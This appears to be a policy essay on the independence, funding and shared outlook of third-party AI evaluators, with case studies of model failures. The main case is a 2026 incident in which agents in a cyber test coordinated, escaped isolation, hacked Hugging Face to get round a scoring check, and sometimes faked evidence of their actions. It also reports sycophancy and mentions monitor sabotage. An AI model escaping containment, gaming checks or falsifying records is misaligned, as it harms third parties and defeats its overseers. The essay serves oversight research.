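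METR takes no payment for its evaluations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It says it relies mainly on donations and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, so a company's staff can't donate in its place. METR's donors may bring shared views and social ties, but these are harder to withdraw after a bad report than payment would be.

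Accenture has many more business ties to Anthropic, the company it evaluates. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years.

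Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, which would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and build a consulting practice around it. Accenture has good reason to want Claude's flaws found because it is a customer, but it also helps other businesses adopt Claude and loses if they start to distrust it. These motives may exist in different departments, and Faculty, the Accenture business in charge of the evaluation, could be well insulated from the sales staff.

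| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Hope of repeat work |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random assignment | Central fund | Few |
| OpenAI's paid assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | Possible model credits |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors | Free use of models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, if Accenture agrees | Anthropic | Large customer and commercial partner |

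Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture arguably passes the financial test because it takes in roughly $70 billion a year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But executives whose careers depend on the Claude business could care much more about Anthropic's goodwill than that percentage suggests.

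Evaluators with other business interests can also become biased without meaning to. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which has sold training data to OpenAI and Cohere while ranking their models. The researchers simulated this by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers.

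GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two new models' replies to about 800 questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, but Claude preferred that model only 39% of the time. Neither judge had any money at stake, but each had helped to shape one of the models. Human experts may behave differently from AI models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real company.

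### Depending on access instead of money

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access. Only Anthropic, for example, can give METR access to Anthropic's internal models, training records and staff. For an organisation whose purpose is to inform the public about such things, losing that access could be worse than losing a fee, because a donor can replace only the fee.

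Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies control the terms of an evaluation whether they pay for it or only agree to it. Paying creates a conflict of interest, but a company that agrees to an unpaid evaluation can still limit what the evaluator reports or decline the next one. Kalkar and colleagues say the whole practice relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

METR had this problem early on. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits for informal trials, but it didn't yet have formal arrangements or commitments to continued access. Its position is stronger now because Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly promised access to embedded evaluators, though these general promises don't guarantee that METR will be one of them.

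METR also says it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their AI, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company withdrew them, METR would have to find other money to pay for that use or do less work. METR's managers could be aware of this without any company threatening it.

Publishing criticism doesn't seem to have lost METR any invitations so far. OpenAI announced METR as one of its embedded evaluators 11 days after METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold. But OpenAI may not have minded criticism of a rival, and it and METR had probably agreed on most of the terms by then. METR is also well enough known that dropping it after a harsh report would look bad, a protection that a small organisation on its first assignment doesn't have.

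A company can turn away even a government evaluator, as Anthropic did when it kept the UK AI Security Institute from testing Mythos 5.1 before release. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute. But other evaluators can see that they may lose access between one model and the next, without the company having to explain why.

When evaluators depend on a company for access, this may affect what they propose to investigate more than what they conclude. An evaluator can defend a harsh conclusion with evidence, and the company would look bad if it retaliated. But if the evaluator never asks to see how executives overruled a safety team, nobody outside will know that it considered asking. We therefore expect the bias to appear as missing investigations, which are much harder to detect than lenient scores.

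### Moving between companies and evaluators

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain when it assesses companies. One of the evaluators in its November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which cites METR's own disclosures.

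METR deserves credit for disclosing the conflict. But disclosure only lets readers discount the report, and they can't know by how much, because they don't know which judgements that evaluator influenced. The study of credit analysts suggests that this is the situation to worry about. Taking the evaluator off the project would have removed the conflict, but they may have been hard to replace.

The same assessment still correctly answered "No" to a question about simultaneous employment from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation. The question covers only whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or its direct competitors, not job talks, recent employment or past consulting. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

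Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past work that the question wouldn't cover. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and contributed to its report on risks at several companies, including OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.

Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. He documents ties and gaps in the rules, but he doesn't show that any finding would have been different without them. Former employees may also be the best people to evaluate a company, because they know where its records are and which of its assurances to doubt. Some left because they disagreed with how the company handled safety, which could bias them against it.

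An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest when a competitor of the company it evaluates has invested in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still owns its stake, one of Goodfire's owners could gain from bad news about OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would still let it evaluate OpenAI. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

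### How much of this applies to AI

No comparable experiment on AI evaluators is known. Researchers could run a small one without a company's cooperation by giving 100 experienced evaluators the same ambiguous transcripts, telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had, and comparing their scores. This would measure imagined loyalty, as the study of 139 auditors did, but not the fear of losing real access.

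Research from other fields makes some bias likely when a company chooses its own evaluator, but it is little help in estimating how large that bias would be. A Gujarat auditor could lose a factory's business by reporting the truth, and could satisfy everyone involved with an invented number. An AI evaluator who invented results could be exposed by colleagues, rival evaluators or the company's own staff, so fabrication on Gujarat's scale seems unlikely. Milder bias, like that found among credit raters, is more plausible because AI evaluation, like credit rating, leaves room for honest disagreement.

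The reform would also be difficult to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do the same job, so the researchers could assign them at random. Randomly assigning the organisations now working with Anthropic and OpenAI might give them work outside their expertise, such as SecureBio assessing deception or Goodfire assessing bioweapons.

Re-checks would work for some findings. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's jailbreak tests and compare the success rates, as the engineering colleges did with the pollution readings. But METR's conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models was low rests on interviews, redacted documents and its researchers' judgement. A second team might disagree in good faith, and no measurement would show which team had been too lenient.

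## Shared views of risk between companies and evaluators

A company and an evaluator that exchange no money may still look for the same failures and miss the same ones. If their staff trained together, have the same friends and hold the same theory of how AI could go wrong, they will probably have similar ideas about what to test. Fees and possible future jobs give an evaluator a reason to go easy on the company. An evaluator without those incentives can criticize the company freely, but if it shares the company's outlook, it will tend to focus on problems the company already worries about. Paying the evaluator from a government fund wouldn't change this, because it would still have the same ideas about what to test.

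The result could be an intellectual monoculture, in which nearly everyone starts from the same assumptions and so nobody notices a mistaken one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential ways in which risk arises and neglect the harms that affect people most.

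In the earlier model, five A-specialists missed type B failures because they weren't good at finding them. People in a monoculture may have the skill to find such failures but never think to look for them.

### From outlook to finding

Suppose a company and its evaluator both believe that the greatest danger is an AI model secretly working against its developers. This belief leads them to examine whether the model could sabotage the company's research or disable its monitors, and to spend little time on the advice the model gives to teenagers.

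Evaluators then design the test around the threat. They give the model chances to hide a flaw in code, and record whether it does so and whether the monitors detect the flaw.

Finally, they have to interpret the result. A model that never sabotages anything may have no tendency to, may be too weak to try, or may have recognised the test. Cotra wrote in September that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment tests. When methods are this unsettled, people's existing beliefs strongly influence their conclusions.

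Someone who used to investigate faulty consumer products might start with users' complaints and test how the model replies to people in crisis. If one user in 10,000 got a dangerous answer, the company and its evaluator might treat that as a minor defect, but the product investigator would multiply the rate by the number of users. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that about a billion people can use these systems. One in 10,000 of them is 100,000 people. The talk also points out that people worry about very different flaws, from hacking to children using AI for companionship, and that a company's own testers can't cover them all.

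Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows where a shared outlook could matter most. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims. Anthropic spends about 12 pages on claim 3, that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and about two on claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient". A short argument can be a good one, but claim 7 is the hardest for a like-minded reviewer to check, because someone with the same theory of danger will probably think of the same threats and find the list complete. The report also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, whose outlook is about as close to the company's as a reviewer's can be.

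Anthropic's report covers three threats, from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's research programme covers the first two. METR proposes to study alignment, companies' control over the AI agents they use internally, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

This overlap doesn't show who influenced whom. Evaluators can also influence a company's agenda, as Apollo Research did when it helped define its assignment at OpenAI. The overlap also doesn't show that anyone chose badly, since competent people who examine the same model will often choose the same tests.

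### Funders, friends and family

Many complaints about the evaluators concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its supporters think that preventing a catastrophe caused by AI is one of the best ways to do this. In the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the movement and to the companies they would be checking. Some White House officials and AI executives also thought that existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading companies.

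*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these ties. Bak-Coleman mapped links between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, which has 12 member organisations. In his summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

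One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani's links may matter more for the variety of the evaluator pool, since OpenAI has embedded both METR and Transluce. If people at the two organisations learned to think about risk from each other, their opinions will not be fully independent.

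Bak-Coleman says he used AI extensively to make the map, and he invites corrections. He also names the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception to the pattern in the forum. A bigger weakness is that he doesn't compare AI with any other field. A map of heart surgeons, the hospitals that employ them and the foundations that fund cardiology would probably also show many connections.

Gyges relies partly on METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks it understates the problem. He writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under a similar rule.

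Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of non-profit work on AI, and its own primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut this tie, but it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, though he admits he can't prove it.

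A common funder can make a field more uniform even if it never asks for a favourable report. A grantmaker that worries about AI catastrophes will mostly support people who want to study them. Even if the grantmaker has no financial stake in Anthropic and the people it supports are entirely honest, fewer of them will want to spend their careers studying whether AI discriminates or gives bad tax advice.

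Holden Karnofsky connects several of these organisations. Gyges reports that he used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Karnofsky and three others wrote the main report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at very low but not fully negligible. METR, whose parent organisation had received funding from Coefficient Giving, wrote the independent review. These ties make it more likely that Karnofsky and the reviewers already agreed on what an AI catastrophe would look like, but they are not evidence that the reviewers did him a favour.

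Curi also reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The two marriages suggest how small this field is, but they don't show whether a particular finding is right.

### Can evaluators come from anywhere else?

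AI companies and safety officials responded to these complaints by telling Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. One Anthropic employee had just left to join METR.

For some kinds of evaluation, evaluators have good reason to hire people with ties to AI companies. People mostly learn how a very large training run goes wrong, or which internal records are worth asking for, by working at one of a few companies. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with friends at those companies would have trouble finding staff who knew what to look for.

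The pool of qualified evaluators is small partly because of how evaluators get access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that evaluations were voluntary and at the companies' discretion, which limited access for evaluators without existing company ties. Evaluators with contacts get work that brings them more contacts, just as a track record brings work that extends it. After a few years the only experienced evaluators will be the well-connected ones, and a company can then truthfully say that nobody else is qualified.

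The scarcity of experts is also a poor excuse when people can learn the subject outside AI companies. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses to prompts vary. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so Syphard has a reason to find fault with other people's evaluations, but these are ordinary engineering problems that a person can think of without having worked at Anthropic.

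Many evaluators and company safety staff are very concerned about catastrophe, so that concern can't show that the two groups think differently. This weakens the argument that evaluators can hardly be too close to the companies because they are often more alarmed about AI. Evaluators may be more alarmed than the companies' sales departments, but they aren't obviously more alarmed than the people they deal with. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported the view of Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who also helped write the internal review of the 2025 sabotage report. According to Cotra, a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon.

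### METR's October review

METR's 20 October review of Anthropic's August risk report doesn't seem lenient, though it was a natural place for any leniency from friendship to show. Jurkovic and colleagues checked Anthropic's argument that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

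They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

People doing a favour for friends wouldn't have written this review, especially when Anthropic could have vetoed all of it. METR had reached harsh verdicts before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed a warning threshold. These reviews are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that METR's ties make it unable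 to criticise Anthropic.

These criticisms are much weaker evidence against the monoculture argument, because they are all about misalignment or automated research. Anthropic had chosen both subjects for its report, and METR was already researching them. An evaluator can severely criticise how a company handles the risks they both study and still miss other risks, so someone has to look outside the shared agenda to find out whether it is complete.

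The material METR used also limited what it could notice. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. For a review in March, METR (2026) had also used outside research, its own measurements of Claude's abilities, and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. A reviewer with its own measurements may find something neither side expected, even if it shares the company's outlook.

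METR's reason for thinking the risk is low also depends on the shared theory. A model's limited abilities are reassuring if a catastrophe requires it to evade the people monitoring it, but less so if a catastrophe could come from thousands of hospitals and banks relying on one model that makes the same innocent mistake everywhere. The second possibility may be far-fetched, but a review of misalignment wouldn't show whether it is.

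None of this means that METR's findings are wrong. Whether Anthropic's monitoring misses dangerous behaviour doesn't depend on who the reviewers know socially. A shared background can make a review better, since people who have spent years thinking about how misalignment could stay hidden are more likely to spot a weak argument that it is absent. A critic who thinks METR got something wrong has to find the error in its evidence or reasoning rather than point to its social ties.

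### What agreement is worth

A shared outlook should, however, affect how much readers learn when an evaluator agrees with a company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a model has a 50% chance of being low-risk, and that the company and the evaluator each judge this correctly 80% of the time. In one case, their mistakes are independent. In the other, shared assumptions lead the evaluator to copy the company's conclusion half the time and judge independently the rest.

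| What the reader hears | Chance of low risk if the evaluator is independent | Chance of low risk if it copies half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company's view, that risk is low | 80% | 80% |
| Both think risk is low | 94% | 86% |
| The company thinks risk is low, the evaluator disagrees | 50% | 50% |

Agreement from an independent evaluator raises the reader's confidence by 14 percentage points, while agreement from a like-minded one raises it by about six. But disagreement is equally informative from either, because an evaluator that disagrees can't have been copying the company's view.

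Readers should therefore give full weight to METR's criticisms of Anthropic and less weight to its agreement that risk is low. It needn't be much less, because METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic while rejecting much of its reasoning, which suggests METR wasn't just repeating what the company believed. Where the two agree on how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, it may be sensible to reduce the weight further, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and two groups with the same assumptions could easily pick the same one.

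### The critics' outlooks

The critics' own views about AI also affect what they think evaluators should examine. Bak-Coleman refers to "crank claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity". Someone who holds that opinion will naturally think that donors, rather than evidence, created a field devoted to loss of control. Gyges believes that only a government can provide real oversight, so no voluntary evaluator could satisfy him, even one with few personal ties to Anthropic. The White House officials who distrust existing evaluators work for an administration that prefers the industry to police itself.

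Other critics think the companies and their evaluators aren't worried enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. He adds that things look "rather grim for everyone" to people who think the problems are well beyond those methods. He and Bak-Coleman could both complain that the evaluators think too much like Anthropic, but they would choose very different replacements.

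A pool of evaluators who all agreed with Bak-Coleman would also be a monoculture. It would probably test thoroughly for discrimination and bad medical advice, but nobody in it would check whether a model sabotages its monitors. That omission would be reckless after a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

People who focus on everyday harms can also define an evaluation too narrowly. Since 2021 New York City has had a law requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring, the kind of subject many critics want evaluators to cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

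In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum lists "differing viewpoints" as a separate condition from independence. Its minimum requirements for independence rule out ownership or control by an AI company, other significant business with one, and payment that depends on the findings. An organisation could meet these requirements and still think as the company does, so it makes sense to ask for differing viewpoints as well.

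### How to measure the effect

Nobody seems to have measured how much a shared outlook changes what evaluators find. The easiest part to measure would be which threats evaluators choose to test for. Researchers could ask 30 experienced evaluators, and 30 people who investigate failures in hospitals, aviation or consumer products, to list the ten AI failures they would test for first, without seeing the company's list. If the evaluators' lists matched the company's on eight failures out of ten and the other group's matched on three, that would be good evidence that current evaluators look for a narrower range of failures.

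The outsiders' extra ideas might still be bad, so the researchers would have to test a random selection from each group's list and count the serious failures. This differs from giving nurses and hackers the same instructions, because here the participants would write the instructions.

A second experiment could measure how reviewers' expectations about AI risk affect how they interpret evidence. Reviewers would first record how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then read the same risk report and judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion. If their earlier estimates predicted their verdicts, the evidence would be influencing them less than readers probably assume. The company would have to give the reviewers the unredacted version, since they might otherwise disagree only because they guessed differently about what it had removed.

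According to Bak-Coleman, METR's conflict-of-interest policy tests for public trust by asking staff to imagine publishing the full details of every potential conflict, and to consider whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would then trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many people would trust it less, just as they would if oil companies' investors funded the groups that checked for pollution. METR could find out by showing the same assessment to several hundred people and giving half of them a description of the organization's ties as well. This would show whether knowing about the ties reduces trust, but not whether the ties make the assessment less accurate.

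Testing for the effect of friendship itself would be harder. An evaluator could give the same evidence to staff with and without close friends at a company and compare their verdicts. But METR has only about 35 employees, and Gyges believes a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. METR would need to pool its results with the other members of the forum to learn much.

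## Failures found by invited evaluators and failures found by others

If companies choose evaluators who overlook certain kinds of failure, we would expect other people to keep finding those kinds. Several well-known failures of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, though well-known failures are not representative of all failures.

The simplest example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. It made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. OpenAI said that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some in-house testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. METR had evaluated GPT-4o the previous August, but it tests how well models can act autonomously. The outside evaluations that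 OpenAI describes cover areas "such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and scheming". Any ChatGPT user could have found the flattery within hours, but no outsider is known to have been asked to look for it.

Two failures involving young people became public in August 2025. Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and introduced parental controls the next month.

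Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Victims and journalists publicised this, regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

In February 2025 a group of academics and other independent researchers, including Jan Betley and Owain Evans, reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They trained the model through a service that OpenAI sold to its customers.

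Here are those failures with four others, two of which invited evaluators found:

| Failure | Who brought it to light | When | Did an invited evaluator have the remit and access? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code made GPT-4o give harmful answers on other subjects | Independent researchers | February 2025 | Access, but no known remit | OpenAI studied the effect and published its results |
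| GPT-4o flattered users | Users | April 2025 | No known remit | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Meta's rules allowed romantic chats with children | Journalists | August 2025 | No known outside testing | Meta removed the passage |
| ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a suicidal teenager | His parents, through a lawsuit | August 2025 | No known remit | OpenAI added parental controls |
| Grok made sexualised images of real people | Users, victims and journalists | Winter 2025–26 | Unknown, because xAI named neither its evaluators nor their subjects | xAI restricted the feature, and regulators investigated |
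| Weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents | METR | March 2026 | Both | METR used the findings in its risk report |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July 2026 | Neither, as far as anyone has disclosed | OpenAI shut the main model down and invited METR to investigate |
| Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | Anthropic | July 2026, disclosed in October | No known access to the runs involved | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |
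| An early GPT-6.2 Astra helped an agent get round the screening of DNA orders | SecureBio | October 2026 | Both | OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release |

The two failures that invited evaluators found concern biology and the control of AI agents, areas the companies had asked them to examine. Finding these failures also required access that ordinary users don't have.

The other failures were missed for different reasons. Any customer could see GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's images, but either nobody was assigned to look for them or nobody was willing to act on the result. The Philadelphia tip and the Hugging Face break-in happened during the companies' own work, so outsiders would have needed much deeper access to see them. Even the people with the most access can be slow to notice failures. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, which the police had meanwhile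 marked as spam.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Most of the agents involved in what followed were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

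Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied them with software. They got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems.

The technical report by OpenAI shows how many chances the company had to notice something earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
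|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a file |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline |
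| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the message board weeks before the attack. The company says the message board's significance wasn't apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response, and that in hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster reaction. To its credit, OpenAI published most of the embarrassing dates itself.

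An invited evaluator might not have done better. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day agents first took control of the server, but the attack came mainly from the research model, in an internal OpenAI test. An embedded evaluator who could read the company's incident records might have seen the 27 June alert and asked why the test was still running. But OpenAI's own responders had the same information and let the test continue, so an evaluator would have helped only by judging that information differently and getting someone to listen.

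### What METR could see and Hugging Face couldn't

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, said it had reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Viewing the attack from outside, the company worked out that a swarm of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered them or who was running the swarm.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Filters that protect the public from hackers can also obstruct people who investigate an attack without the model provider's approval.

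METR had very different material. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

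About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up work, and some risked ruining their own chances at the test to gain information for the others. Hugging Face could tell from its log that many agents were active, but not how they had organised themselves.

METR also reached a different view of the motive. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce a passing answer for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They broke into another company largely to get round this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented.

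How to prevent a repeat depends on why the agents attack. If they want to steal answers, a company can store the answers more securely, but that won't help much if they attack other systems to learn about the scoring.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had also tried to falsify evidence by making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small tests of the technique, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones, because those would be harder to find.

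### The limits of METR's access

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for METR and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited it back twice, and on the third visit supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have got a weaker account, perhaps without knowing how much was missing.

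The agreed scope covered seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the other. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and what happened after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by 19 July agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. METR's remit also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's response, and how training had produced the behaviour.

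According to The Decoder, METR thinks outside investigators in cases like this should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, it got most of the records and the interviews. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and the training data was outside METR's remit.

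Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, with roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR caught that error but expects that it missed others.

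METR worried that a harsh report would make AI companies less willing to invite investigators after the next incident, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions, but its admission is the most direct evidence so far that dependence on access affects what an unpaid evaluator writes, although it doesn't show which sentences would have been different.

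On the whole, the investigation strongly supports giving outside evaluators access. In six days, three people learned things that Hugging Face couldn't have learned from its own logs, however skilled its staff. But they arrived after the attack to study a known failure, so the case shows that invited evaluators can explain a failure well, not that they can find one.

### What followed the break-in

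OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July. It promised tighter isolation of its test systems, closer monitoring of what agents write in their reasoning, and a central incident response team. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill cited the attack as an example but that its draft was dated 13 July, before the attack was publicly disclosed. The attack therefore can't have inspired the original draft, though it may have helped promote the bill.

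The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's order. They would also have to report certain serious events, but only those that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. Unless officials read the exception narrowly, OpenAI might not have to report a similar accident under this law.

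### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Finding a failure helps little if nobody fixes it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 reports on advanced AI models and looked for public evidence of responses to them. The reports were by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and dated from March 2023 to August 2026.

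| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate company response on the public record | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

Casper and colleagues found no adequate public response to 86% of the significant findings. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

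A finding counts as having received a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model or a new restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. If a company quietly fixes a flaw after an evaluator's phone call, the finding still counts among the 154 without a response. If companies had quietly fixed half of those 154, the actual response rate would be 57% (102 of 179 findings) instead of 14%.

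Companies have ordinary reasons to fix flaws quietly. An engineer may repair several in one training run, and a system card has little space for credits. Some findings also came out only a few months before the study, which may not have been long enough for a company to document a fix. The 86% is therefore an estimate of how often the public can't verify a response, and the share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower. The figure is still worrying, because a company that has fixed a serious flaw can usually say so in one sentence without revealing how to exploit it.

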